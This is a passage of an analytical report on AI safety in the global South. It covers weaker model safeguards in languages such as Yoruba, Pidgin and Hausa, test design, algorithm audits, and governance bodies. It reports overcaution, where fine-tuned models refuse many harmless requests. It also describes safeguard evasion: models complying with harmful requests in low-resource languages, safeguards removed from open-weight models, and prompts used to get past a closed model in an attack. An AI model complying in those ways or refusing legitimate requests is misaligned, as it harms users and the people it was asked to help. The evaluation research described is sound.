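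This pattern suggests that a model is most dangerous in a language it has only partly learned, when it is fluent enough to help with harmful requests but has not learned to refuse them. Six models are too few to prove this, and they differ in many ways besides their ability in Yoruba. But it would explain why Anyanwu and colleagues found only a weak correlation between comprehension and harm in Yoruba (r = 0.25), since a straight line is a poor fit if harm rises and then falls as comprehension improves.

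Pidgin is in some ways more worrying than Yoruba. Four of the six models gave harmful answers more often in Pidgin than in English, while only two did so in Yoruba. Most of the models understood Pidgin much better than Yoruba, so more of their answers were usable. In Pidgin, the models did worst on stereotypes about Nigerian groups, giving harmful answers to 44% of those prompts.

These figures come from a sample of about 120 answers per model and language. Chance could easily produce differences of less than about 12 points, which includes GPT-4o mini's rise in Pidgin but not its rise in Yoruba. The graders recorded GPT-4o mini as understanding only 50% of the English prompts, probably because they counted many of its refusals as failures to understand. This problem does not affect its Yoruba score, because it refused almost nothing in that language.

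A developer's list of supported languages can be misleading. Aya 101's developers trained it on 101 languages, including Yoruba, but it understood only 28% of the Yoruba prompts and had the highest rate of harmful answers in English.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Most of the evidence is about old models. The newest model in the Nigerian study, Qwen3 32B, came out in April 2025, and the joint exercise used models from 2024. Anyanwu and colleagues published in October 2026 and used Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much newer model, to help debug their code. They say limited funding and computing power restricted what they could test.

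Official and industry bodies still describe the gap as current. In July 2026, the United Nations Scientific Panel wrote that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in low-resource languages than in English, but the multilingual safety study it cited dates from 2024. The same month, Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) acknowledged that safety training can degrade outside English, especially in low-resource languages and mixed-language prompts. The Forum represents leading AI developers, who presumably have an incentive to report that the problem is solved. The report also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a failure in any language could endanger people who do not speak it. However, one of its main examples is the joint exercise, which tested 2024 models.

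The Panel made a narrower claim in November. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarizes a new brief by the Panel, people can bypass safety protections more easily in "some" low-resource languages. This wording fits the Nigerian results better than the general statement in July. Gemini 2.0 Flash shows that even an older model can be about as safe in Yoruba and Pidgin as in English.

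The best current models have probably narrowed the gap in widely spoken languages, because they generally understand those languages better and their developers have known about the problem for years. This is an inference, and it is not enough evidence for a health ministry to buy a chatbot. People also still use older and smaller models, particularly open-weight ones. And if models are most dangerous when they only partly understand a language, a new model could be safer than its predecessor in Yoruba but more dangerous in a smaller language it has only begun to handle.

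### Translated tests and tests by native speakers

The cheapest way to test a model in another language is to translate an English test. This also makes results easy to compare, because each question has an English version. But a harmful question can become less harmful in translation. In the joint exercise, the Malay translation turned a request to forge someone's handwriting into a request to copy it, which sounds much more innocent. The Telugu team worked from English versions of questions that were originally in Japanese, so any error in the first translation passed into the second.

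Local law can also change what a prompt tests. Canada's team graded the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind, and found that *The Waste Land* had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt meant to test whether a model would violate the poem's copyright could not do so. These mistakes usually make a model look safer than it is, because a harmless question rarely gets a harmful answer. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), who worked on Hausa, likewise found in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* that machine translation softened harmful language, and they had people restore it by hand.

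The UN Scientific Panel's November brief favours test sets developed with native speakers, which countries can use to check systems in their own languages and settings. Several teams have started to build them. *AfriGuard* (2026) covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. Its team drew up categories of harm and realistic scenarios, wrote safe and unsafe prompts for them, and translated the results, with people checking the work along the way. The safe prompts matter because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Anyanwu and colleagues note that another project, the Amplify Initiative, collected 8,091 test questions in seven languages from 155 experts. That is about 52 questions per expert, so contributing doesn't have to take up too much of an expert's time.

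Qualified annotators are harder to find in some languages than in others. *AfriGuard* chose its languages partly by whether such annotators were available, which is sensible but leaves out the languages with the fewest specialists. Even for Yoruba, Anyanwu and colleagues found so few annotators that they began with Google Translate and had a native linguist correct the result. Native speakers can also disagree about what is offensive, especially across regions and generations, so two graders cannot represent 42 million people.

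A sensible test would use both translated questions, to check whether a model treats the same request differently in two languages, and local questions, to find harms that no English test includes.

### Adjusting an existing model

Training a new model for every language would be far too expensive, so researchers try to adjust existing models. Banerjee and colleagues describe a method that finds the parts of a model most responsible for harmful answers in each language and changes only those, about 3% of its parameters. It improved safety in all ten languages of XThreatBench without reducing the model's general ability. Another of their methods restores the model's attention to dangerous words in mixed-language messages and recovers about 80% of the lost safety. If the same recovery rate applied to their main figures, harmful compliance would fall from 69% to about 21%, which is still more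 than twice the rate in English.

Lemofouet and colleagues tried a more conventional approach in Hausa. They machine-translated 10,000 harmful requests with model answers from English and had people correct 3,000 of them. They then used the data to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on two graphics processors. A university can afford the method they used, low-rank adaptation, because it adds a small number of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

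Some versions were trained only to imitate good answers. Others then also went through preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. The scores for helpfulness and language quality run from 0 to 1.

| Version | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness | Language quality of answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Imitation, 3,000 corrected examples | 40.5% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
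| Imitation, all 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Imitation, then preference training, all examples | 11.0% | 0.24 | 0.04 |

No version was safe, helpful and fluent at once. Imitation training taught the model to refuse in better Hausa, but also to refuse many harmless questions. Preference training removed most of these excessive refusals but made the Hausa much worse. Adding the 7,000 uncorrected examples helped at the imitation stage, which is encouraging for languages with few translators. But the researchers did not train a version on uncorrected examples alone, so their results do not show how much the human corrections contributed.

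The experiment also could not show any gain in safety, because every version, including the original, refused all harmful requests according to the AI judge. The original model got this score mostly because it failed to produce coherent Hausa, and the judge counted incoherent answers as safe. Anyanwu and colleagues counted similar nonsense in Yoruba as a failure to refuse, so Llama 3.1 8B got a refusal rate of zero. A buyer who saw only the two refusal rates would think that one model was perfectly safe and the other had no safeguards, when both had failed to understand. Published refusal rates should therefore come with a measure of comprehension.

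Outsiders can make these adjustments only to open-weight models. If ChatGPT fails in Hausa, only OpenAI can retrain it, though a ministry could run its own filter over the answers. Another option is to translate every message into English and filter the translation, but Banerjee and colleagues report that translation-based filters often miss risks and sometimes misclassify text because of translation errors. A university in Kano can strengthen the Hausa safeguards of an open-weight model, but someone else can also remove them.

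### The next thousand languages

In its July report, the UN Scientific Panel cited an estimate that more than 1,000 languages now have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI systems. This is consistent with Stanford HAI's count of more than 6,000 digitally disadvantaged languages out of just over 7,000. The estimate describes what developers could do. It doesn't show how well models work in those languages today, much less whether their safeguards work. The joint exercise, XThreatBench, *AfriGuard* and the Nigerian study together cover 26 languages.

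Developers have a commercial reason to make models fluent in the remaining languages, at least the larger ones, but a weaker reason to make them safe in those languages. If fluency comes first, speakers will get models that only half understand their language. The Panel calls for targeted investment, public datasets and benchmarks for underrepresented languages. Its advice would be better if it also asked developers to publish safety results for each language they claim to support, and to have models indicate when they do not understand.

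At roughly 1,000 answers per language and five minutes per answer, as in the clinic example, people could grade one model in 1,000 languages in about 83,000 hours, which is only a year's work for around 45 people. In practice, the work would need at least 2,000 part-time graders, two for each language, and someone would have to find, train and pay them in places where few people have ever done this job.

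## Which harms the main safety programmes cover and which they miss

The systems that score people for welfare, credit or policing are often ordinary statistical models, not chatbots. Chatbot safeguards would not protect a family whose benefits depend on a score in a government database, even if they worked in every language. Critics say the main safety programmes test frontier models for possible future disasters, while nobody examines these simpler systems, which already affect people in the global South.

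### How few systems anyone has audited

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) looked for audits of AI systems in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and found fewer than twenty in ten years. They define an audit as an independent examination of a particular system's data, behaviour or effects, with documented findings. They found no fully published audits in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

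The count is rough, but it probably doesn't exaggerate the scarcity. The paper describes only eight cases that fit its definition, and in two the client never released the report. Three of the other six examined commercial face and speech recognition services in India. That leaves three published audits of systems that institutions were using on the public: a tool that predicts which Brazilian hospital patients will deteriorate, a programme in the Argentine province of Salta that predicted teenage pregnancies, and a face recognition system in Buenos Aires.

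In Buenos Aires, the law allowed officials to use the system only to find people on a list of fugitives. In 2022, experts examining the system under a court order found that it had processed searches for more than 15,000 people not on the list, and a court ruled it unconstitutional. The evidence is thinner for credit, the third area in the charge. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* relies on an anecdotal account of loan software that turned down black women in South Africa.

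Galdon Clavell and Magaard contrast the few audits in the Global South with the 524 British firms that sell AI assurance, which means checking whether an AI system is trustworthy and reporting the result. This compares a number of audits with a number of companies, and rich countries also have a poor record on audits. New York City requires employers to get a yearly bias audit of their hiring algorithms, but fewer than 5% of the employers covered had published one.

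The paper, written by people who work with the auditing group Eticas, blames a lack of money rather than skill. Eticas carried out thirteen light assessments for Germany's development agency, GIZ, between 2022 and 2026. The systems included a landslide warning model in Rwanda and a tool that estimates coffee yields in Uganda. Eticas found fixable problems in every system, and the developers cooperated. But a team that fixed everything received no certificate, no advantage in winning contracts and no better funding.

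Galdon Clavell and Magaard therefore want funders to require independent evaluation and publication of the results as a condition of funding. They point to medicine, where journals began in 2005 to require researchers to register trials in advance. Among large, publicly funded heart trials in the United States, the share with positive results fell from 57% before registration became standard to 8% afterwards. Registering a trial is different from publishing an audit, but the example suggests that voluntary reporting can hide many unfavourable results.

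The remedy would work best in countries that depend on aid. By the paper's own estimate, dedicated funding for AI in development comes to $350–600 million a year. Brazil's national AI plan alone is worth roughly $1 billion a year, with less than 0.5% of it for oversight, and foreign donors can't attach conditions to it. The thirteen assessments also say little about whether local teams could do the same work, because Eticas had several hundred audits and assessments behind it. (Eticas has a commercial arm that sells audits, so it would gain if funders took this advice.)

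### What the institutes and the international report cover

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that AI safety institutes will not close this gap. They describe the institutes as designed only to monitor frontier models for a few dangers: biological and cyber capabilities, loss of control and election interference. That description is too narrow. In 2025, teams from eight countries and the EU tested AI agents for fraud and leaks of personal information (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). Fraud is a present danger, and Kenya's team wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

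The paper's claim that the institutes do not examine systems already in use is better supported. The agents in that exercise worked with simulated tools, and nobody tested a service that Kenyans rely on.

Some governments with safety institutes do test finished applications through other programmes. The American standards agency that houses the US institute has tested seven applications, and in 2025 a Singaporean regulator helped pair 17 companies that use AI with 16 specialist testers. A welfare ministry in a poor country could copy either programme, but neither makes anyone responsible for checking that ministry's systems.

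The paper also puts the institutes' average budget at $10 million. This doesn't fit the figures in Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief published by the non-profit Partnership on AI in February 2026. Dias gives 2025 allocations of $82 million for the American institute, $65 million for the British one and $51 million for the EU's. Even if the other eight members that Galdon Clavell and Magaard count had nothing, the average across all eleven would be $18 million. The higher figure strengthens their complaint about priorities, since it means governments are spending more on frontier testing than a $10 million average implies.

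Galdon Clavell and Magaard also make a more important mistake. They treat the *International AI Safety Report* as the first report of the institutes' network, and cite its focus on frontier models as evidence of what the institutes are for. Governments commissioned the report after the Bletchley summit, and an independent team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes it, so its contents are not evidence of the institutes' mandates. The confusion may arise because Britain's institute shares the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

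The criticism also fits the 2026 edition better than the 2025 edition, which the paper cites. The 2025 edition covered bias and privacy and had a section on the global divide in AI research and development. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They present this as a division of labour with bodies that consider broader concerns, such as the UN Scientific Panel.

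The 2026 edition has no chapter on developing countries, welfare, credit or policing. It does have chapters on AI-assisted crime, cyberattacks, unreliable systems and jobs, which matter as much in Nairobi as in London. It says the harm from scams is well documented, but systematic data on how common or severe it is remain limited. The African Centre for Technology Studies in Nairobi and the Kenyan technology company Qhala were among the outside reviewers, so African organisations could comment on drafts. But the published report offers little help to a minister deciding whether to trust a welfare algorithm.

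*Whose Safety?* (2026) goes further and reports that AI safety research makes no attempt to address racism against Black people or other racial harm. Such an absolute finding depends heavily on which papers count as safety research. Under a broad definition, the 2025 report's treatment of bias would be an exception, as would the Nigerian tests that asked models for stereotypes about ethnic groups.

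### Why tests built elsewhere miss local harms

More testing would help less than it should if the tests looked for the wrong things. Dias, who consulted practitioners in Africa, Latin America and East and Southeast Asia, gives several examples of how methods from rich countries go wrong:

- A widely used test of bias in language models covers age, disability, gender, nationality, appearance, race, religion, social class and sexual orientation. It leaves out caste, a common basis for discrimination in India.
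- Tests for hateful language may miss the coded words that people use to insult a group in a particular country.
- Developers of tools that spot AI-generated pictures and recordings have often not allowed for poor-quality files, or for files that people have altered several times. Fact-checkers in poorer countries have to deal with both.

Evaluators can fix some of these tests. To make the bias test work in India, a team checked its question templates by hand, asked people to judge whether each one made sense there, translated them into seven languages and designed new measures, all before running any experiments. The Indian group Tattle worked with Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists and people affected by abuse to write about a thousand prompts about hate speech and sex crimes. This work is slow, but it needs no special hardware, and other testers can reuse the results.

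Local law can be harder to work around. AICE Africa, a Kenyan research organisation, had to assess AI systems without breaking rules on personal data and where companies may store it. It resorted to a difficult and expensive method that left the data on people's own devices and used blockchain encryption. Dias thinks removing names and other identifying details could have protected people equally well and much more cheaply.

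Paid assurance also tends to cover the harms that concern foreign regulators. One practitioner told Dias that in the global South, mainly companies with international clients pay for assurance, because laws such as the EU's AI Act create the demand. A lender in Kampala that serves only Ugandans has no such reason to pay.

Dias's brief collects examples but does not measure how often imported tests fail. Imported tests can still be useful. For example, a test of whether a model can write working attack code gives much the same result in Kampala as in London. They work least well where the harm depends on who the victims are, what they say to one another and which records the government keeps about them.

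### Why African researchers also worry about frontier models

A pandemic started with an AI model's help would reach Nigeria whether or not the country builds models. The same is true of a cyberattack or an AI system that escapes human control. These dangers may be less certain than the harm from a biased welfare score, but a country can't avoid them by choosing its own software carefully.

African researchers have been writing about catastrophic risks from AI for years. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) examined what countries in the global South could do to govern AI that might cause catastrophes. In the 2024 paper on highly capable AI, Abungu and colleagues argue that "being concerned about AI in a general way will not suffice", partly because weapons that make wars deadlier would do particular damage in Africa, which had about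 31 armed conflicts involving governments in 2020. *Toward an African Agenda* also lists the danger that armed groups in Nigeria or Mali could capture AI-enabled weapons, along with scams and biased lending.

African governments pay most attention to harms that are already visible. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) reviews 35 speeches and statements by ten African governments and the African Union, along with national AI strategies. All of them presented AI as a route to development. Where they discussed safety, they mostly covered disinformation, privacy, bias, cybercrime and jobs, and said little about loss of control or the concentration of power in a few companies and states.

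If this is right, African governments have the opposite blind spot to the one critics see in the safety institutes. Iluobe and Selvan overstate the case when they conclude that such longer-term risks seem to get no attention, since they also report that Kenya's strategy discusses data colonialism and the power of technology platforms. Their sample is small, and public speeches are a weak guide to what officials do, but their findings still undermine the idea that rich countries worry about the future while everyone else worries about the present.

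Some critics in the South do not want either kind of test to be the main remedy. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement* (2026) calls for an end to "AI extractivism", action against corporate impunity and investment in public computing power. An audit might show that a system treats poor people unfairly, but it would not raise the wages of people who label its training data.

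Frontier model tests and audits of welfare scores compete for resources less than some argue. A frontier test needs a developer's cooperation, secure computers and sometimes virologists, and rich countries have their own reasons to pay for it. An audit of a welfare score needs a statistician and permission to see the ministry's records. Closing a frontier testing laboratory in London would therefore not increase the number of auditors in Kampala.

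Work on the harms that the main safety programmes cover competes with work on the harms they miss, both for donors' attention and for the few evaluators that a country like Kenya has. Those evaluators should usually start with AI systems already in use in their own country, because foreign institutes are unlikely to check those systems.

### Three harms and the bodies that could deal with them

The table makes the dispute more concrete by listing who would probably deal with each of three harms.

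| Case | Who would test for it | Who might notice it | Where a victim could turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mobile-money scam run with AI in a local language | AI developers and safety institutes, in some languages | The victim, the payment company, the AI developer | The payment company, its regulator, the police |
| A faulty welfare score | An auditor, if the ministry or a funder pays for one | Caseworkers, campaigners, journalists | The ministry, the courts |
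| A frontier model misused against a national bank | AI developers and a few institutes test the model; the bank tests its own network | The bank's security staff, the AI developer, a national incident team | The bank or the government, and police in several countries |

#### The mobile-money scam

*Toward an African Agenda* reports that criminals in Ghana use deepfakes to impersonate people's relatives and ask for mobile money. The safety institutes' agent tests come closest to covering this. Seah and colleagues report that the agents behaved safely in only about 35% of the fraud tasks, though the testers had deliberately given them few guardrails, so a finished product might do better. But the tests included none of Ghana's indigenous languages. And an agent that refuses to send a phishing message does not stop someone from cloning a voice with other software.

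The tests were also least reliable where local-language scams are the concern. Two AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and they disagreed with human graders most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya wrote tasks about local frauds, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore's institute ran them and that the scoring used Singapore's methods. The records do not show whether Kenya wanted this arrangement.

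Nobody sees the whole of a scam in progress. The AI developer may see the criminal's requests, while the mobile-money company sees the payment but not the conversation. Developers do sometimes catch misuse in Ghana. OpenAI, for example, banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments on its own social media posts around the country's presidential election. But those comments were public, and a private call from someone pretending to be a cousin is much harder to spot.

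A Ghanaian victim can complain to the payment company and then to the central bank, which supervises it. The company may answer that the customer chose to send the money. In Britain, payment law has required banks since October 2024 to refund most victims who were tricked into making a transfer, up to £85,000. A similar rule for mobile money would help victims whether or not the criminal used AI, though the companies would probably pass some of the cost on to customers.

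#### The faulty welfare score

The best evidence on welfare scoring comes from one of the two audits that clients never released. Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas examined a Latin American government's model that used 280 facts about each child's family and surroundings to score 3.9 million children for risk. Every month, the system gave local offices in a pilot scheme lists of children to follow up. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe the findings without naming the country.

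Officials wanted to find children whose rights were at risk and thought the model predicted this, but the developers had trained it to predict which children would enter a programme that separated them from their families. The developers had tried five possible targets and chosen the one the model could predict best. A child whom the authorities had never noticed could be in great danger and still get a low score.

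The headline measure of accuracy was also misleading. The model scored 0.94 out of 1 for how well it ranked children by risk, but only about 3 children in 1,000 were ever separated, and the score is a poor guide to how the model performs at the point where it raises an alert. The system flagged the 5% of children it ranked as highest risk, which caught 73% of those who were later separated. Among 10,000 children, it would flag 500, including about 22 of the 30 or so who would be separated, and miss the other 8.

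Indigenous children got higher scores even though the developers had left indigenous status out of the model, which shows that omitting a sensitive attribute doesn't remove its influence. Foreign children were less likely to be flagged than citizens, possibly because many had no national identity number and so barely appeared in the records. The developers had also left 16- and 17-year-olds out of the training data, but the system still scored them.

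No AI safety institute would have found any of this, because the system was not a frontier model and had nothing to do with biology or hacking. An international body that had funded the system prompted the audit, and the ministry received the report in March 2020, but the funder's pressure did not get the findings published. Galdon Clavell and Magaard are therefore right to insist that a contract should settle the terms of publication before anyone knows the results.

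Outsiders may not be able to examine a system at all. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana that links people's records and can affect their access to welfare. It could not get access, so it published its method and human rights findings instead. The Buenos Aires case shows that a court can force a system to be opened to scrutiny, but someone has to know about the system and be able to pay for a lawsuit, and a parent whose child never appeared on a list would have no reason to sue.

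Rich countries' safety institutes do not audit welfare systems either, but other bodies there may catch the failures. Dutch tax officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm. Journalists, the data protection authority and a parliamentary inquiry exposed the scandal, and the government resigned in January 2021. It promised each wronged family at least €30,000. This took years, and many families lost their savings first, so the Dutch example supports having several checks rather than relying on any one.

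#### The attack on a national bank

Frontier testing is most useful in the third case. Developers and Britain's AI Security Institute already measure how well models can break into networks, and the safeguards they improve as a result can protect a bank in Dhaka as well as one in London. This protection fails if attackers use an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, or use prompts to get past a closed model's safeguards, as happened in the attack on Mexican government agencies.

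Even a perfect test of the model would not reveal whether the bank's own network is secure. Someone has to test the network separately and monitor it afterwards. Kenya recorded about 840 million "cyber threats" in the last three months of 2024, a figure that *Toward an African Agenda* repeats. The figure is almost no guide to how many attacks succeeded, but it suggests how many alerts a bank's security staff have to sort through to find a serious one.

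Recovering the money is harder still, as a theft from Bangladesh's central bank showed, though it did not involve AI. In February 2016, hackers used the bank's own credentials to order transfers from its account in New York, and $81 million went to the Philippines. Bangladesh got back about $15 million that year. The rest had disappeared into casinos, and the lawsuits went on for years in courts on two continents.

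## Which countries take part in governing AI safety

Few governments in the global South help decide what the main safety programmes test. More of them sit on international AI forums than did in 2023, but the forums that admit the most countries generally have the least power over AI developers.

### The count of 118 countries

The best-known figure on exclusion comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The body's 39 experts, whom the UN Secretary-General had appointed, sampled seven international initiatives and counted which governments were party to each:

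- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial declaration (2024)

Only the seven members of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) took part in all of the AI governance initiatives examined, and 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none. The finding about the G7 is less striking than it sounds, because the initiatives included at least one G7 statement, which other countries could not join.

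The figure of 118 countries that joined none of the seven initiatives is more informative, but it has limits too. The sample left out regional agreements and UN agreements, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Only about 30% of the world's people live in the 118 countries, because China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria had each joined at least one initiative. The experts also later proposed new UN bodies, so they had a reason to prefer a sample that showed a need for such bodies.

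Even so, the regional gap is too large for the choice of sample to explain. All 29 countries in the UN's Western group had joined at least one initiative, compared with 6 of the 54 in Africa. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI also found that the major initiatives paid little attention to access to computing power, capacity building, discrimination against marginalised groups and the use of AI in armed conflict, all of which were priorities in the regions they left out.

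The UN's experts expected their count to be out of date within months. The biggest change came in February 2026, when India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries that endorsed the summit's declaration, along with the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund. About 29 of the 90, including Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Fiji, had been in none of the seven initiatives. Adding this declaration to the experts' sample would reduce the number of countries left out from 118 to about 89.

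The table compares the 2024 count with the New Delhi list and the membership of the UN Scientific Panel. The Western group includes the United States, Canada, Australia and Israel.

| UN regional group | Member states | In none of the seven initiatives, 2024 | Endorsed the New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Members of the UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 | 24 | 10 |
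| Latin America and Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 13 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 16 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 25 | 15 |

Nigeria and South Africa did not endorse the New Delhi declaration, although both counted as included in 2024. A government can attend a summit and decide not to sign, so a missing signature doesn't prove that a country was excluded. About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. The UN's figure for countries left out is also 118, but this is a coincidence.

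### The summits and the New Delhi declaration

The host of an AI summit decides whom to invite, picks the theme and leads the drafting. Britain invited fewer than 30 governments to Bletchley in 2023 and made safety the theme. India invited far more and organised its summit around seven topics. Only one, trustworthiness, is closely related to safety, and the others include skills, energy efficiency and the use of AI in science.

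The declaration has short passages on access and safety. On access, governments recognise the importance of making AI resources affordable so that every country can develop and use AI, and they take note of a voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. On safety, under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", they support "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. They also recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that any country could adapt. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the text, and no government commits to any testing.

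Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the summit's declaration contained no concrete commitments. This helps explain how the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel could all endorse it. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit a year earlier.

Most of the endorsers probably had little effect on the wording. On 10 February, officials in Brussels sent member states a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which matches the final text apart from a few corrections of grammar and spelling. Some governments may have changed earlier drafts, but a delegation that first saw the text at the summit nine days later was endorsing a finished document.

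India got two voluntary commitments from AI companies. The first, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, is to produce evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs, skills and productivity. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* adds that companies agreed to develop benchmarks for how well models perform in many languages. Abhishek Singh, of India's AI Mission, said these are needed because developers test most models mainly in English, while India has 22 official languages.

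A company can drop a voluntary commitment at any time, and a model that performs well in Telugu is not necessarily safe in Telugu. But these commitments come closer than anything in the declaration to addressing the problem of safeguards that are weaker in languages other than English.

### The international network of AI safety institutes

The United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and played a large part in choosing its members. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement in Seoul and were potential members. In September 2024, the American secretaries of commerce and state announced that Kenya, which had no institute, would be the final member instead.

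In December 2025, members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records that Britain became its coordinator. In July 2026, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* still listed the same ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

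Digital Watch reports that Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, calls Kenya the network's only member from the global South. Singapore would also count if the global South were defined by dependence on foreign frontier models. India has a safety institute but has not joined, even though the network planned to meet at India's summit. China is not a member either, so the network has no official link to the government of the world's second-largest producer of AI models. Technical ability doesn't determine membership, since India would otherwise have joined before Kenya.

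Members help to design joint tests and write guidance for other evaluators. For example, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members agreed on the need to consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. Kenya can claim only part of the credit for this agreement. It had good reason to want it, and its team had graded Kiswahili answers in the network's joint test of safeguards, but Singapore and Japan had similar reasons and had also worked on that test.

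Kenya has not always sent a representative to the network's meetings. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists representatives of every member except Kenya at the July 2025 meeting in Vancouver. Kenya may simply have lacked the travel budget, and it did contribute to the tests that members discussed there. Mwananchi's *Kenya must take lead in shaping the future of AI* overstates Kenya's role by describing it as a leader of testing in the network, since Singapore and Britain led the two parts of the exercise that members presented in Vancouver.

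Tech Policy Press's *Why the global AI safety agenda cannot see African harms* welcomes Kenya's membership but argues that Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported models and run its own tests.

### The UN Scientific Panel

Scientists can apply to the UN Scientific Panel without their government's permission. An open call in autumn 2025 attracted more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Guterres recommended 40 of the applicants, with no more than two of any nationality, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. The members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and the journalist Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs.

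Western countries are overrepresented on the United Nations list of members. The Western group has 15% of the UN's member states but 15 of the 40 seats, or 38%. Africa has 28% of the states and 20% of the seats. Relative to population, Asia is the most underrepresented, since its regional group contains more than half of the world's people but has a quarter of the seats. Seats are still spread much more evenly than in the international network of AI safety institutes, where one member in ten is African and none is Latin American.

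The comparison is a little unfair because the network's members are governments, while the Panel's are individuals. Uganda's government has no right to instruct Joyce Nakatumba Nabende, the Panel's Ugandan member. A Ugandan scientist may have useful knowledge of which local harms to ask about, but having one on the Panel does not give Uganda a vote.

Governments voted on the appointments to the UN's artificial intelligence panel because the United States insisted. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records a vote of 117 to 2 on 12 February 2026, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, whom it accused of close ties to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial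 intelligence* reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

The vote was lopsided, but the 117 countries in favor make up about 61% of member states, and 72 cast no vote. Paraguay and Tunisia, which were not among the 117, are both developing countries, so the global South does not always vote as a bloc.

Besides its annual report, the Panel can publish shorter briefs on subjects it chooses. It cannot set rules, and its mandate excludes military AI. That subject is of particular interest to countries with armed conflicts, and the UN's experts had found it missing from the major initiatives in 2024.

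Governments can still press the Panel to study what they care about. At the vote in February, China urged it to treat building countries' AI capacity as a "core issue". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, called for these countries to be fairly included in AI governance. In November, the Panel published a brief on capacity building. The requests may have helped, but the Panel's mandate already covered the subject, so it might have written the brief anyway.

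Danish (2026) wrote *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* for the South Centre, a think tank that developing countries set up in Geneva. Danish proposes that the Panel estimate how much value foreign companies extract from the South's data, find out who gains and who loses when AI replaces workers, and examine ways of sharing the benefits. The Panel would also map the many forums on AI and check whether each represents developing countries' priorities. Most of these questions are economic. They matter, but answering all of them would leave the Panel less time to study whether models are safe.

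### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Every UN member state can attend the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first full session on 6–7 July 2026. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it, so a developing country helped run the preparations. The next session will be in New York in 2027.

Guterres said that 111 of the countries taking part were new to AI discussions. If so, the Dialogue reached many governments that the earlier initiatives had missed. But at least 20 or so of the 111 must have endorsed an international text on AI before, because only about 89 countries had joined neither the seven earlier initiatives nor the New Delhi declaration. All 111 also already belonged to the UN, whose General Assembly had adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024.

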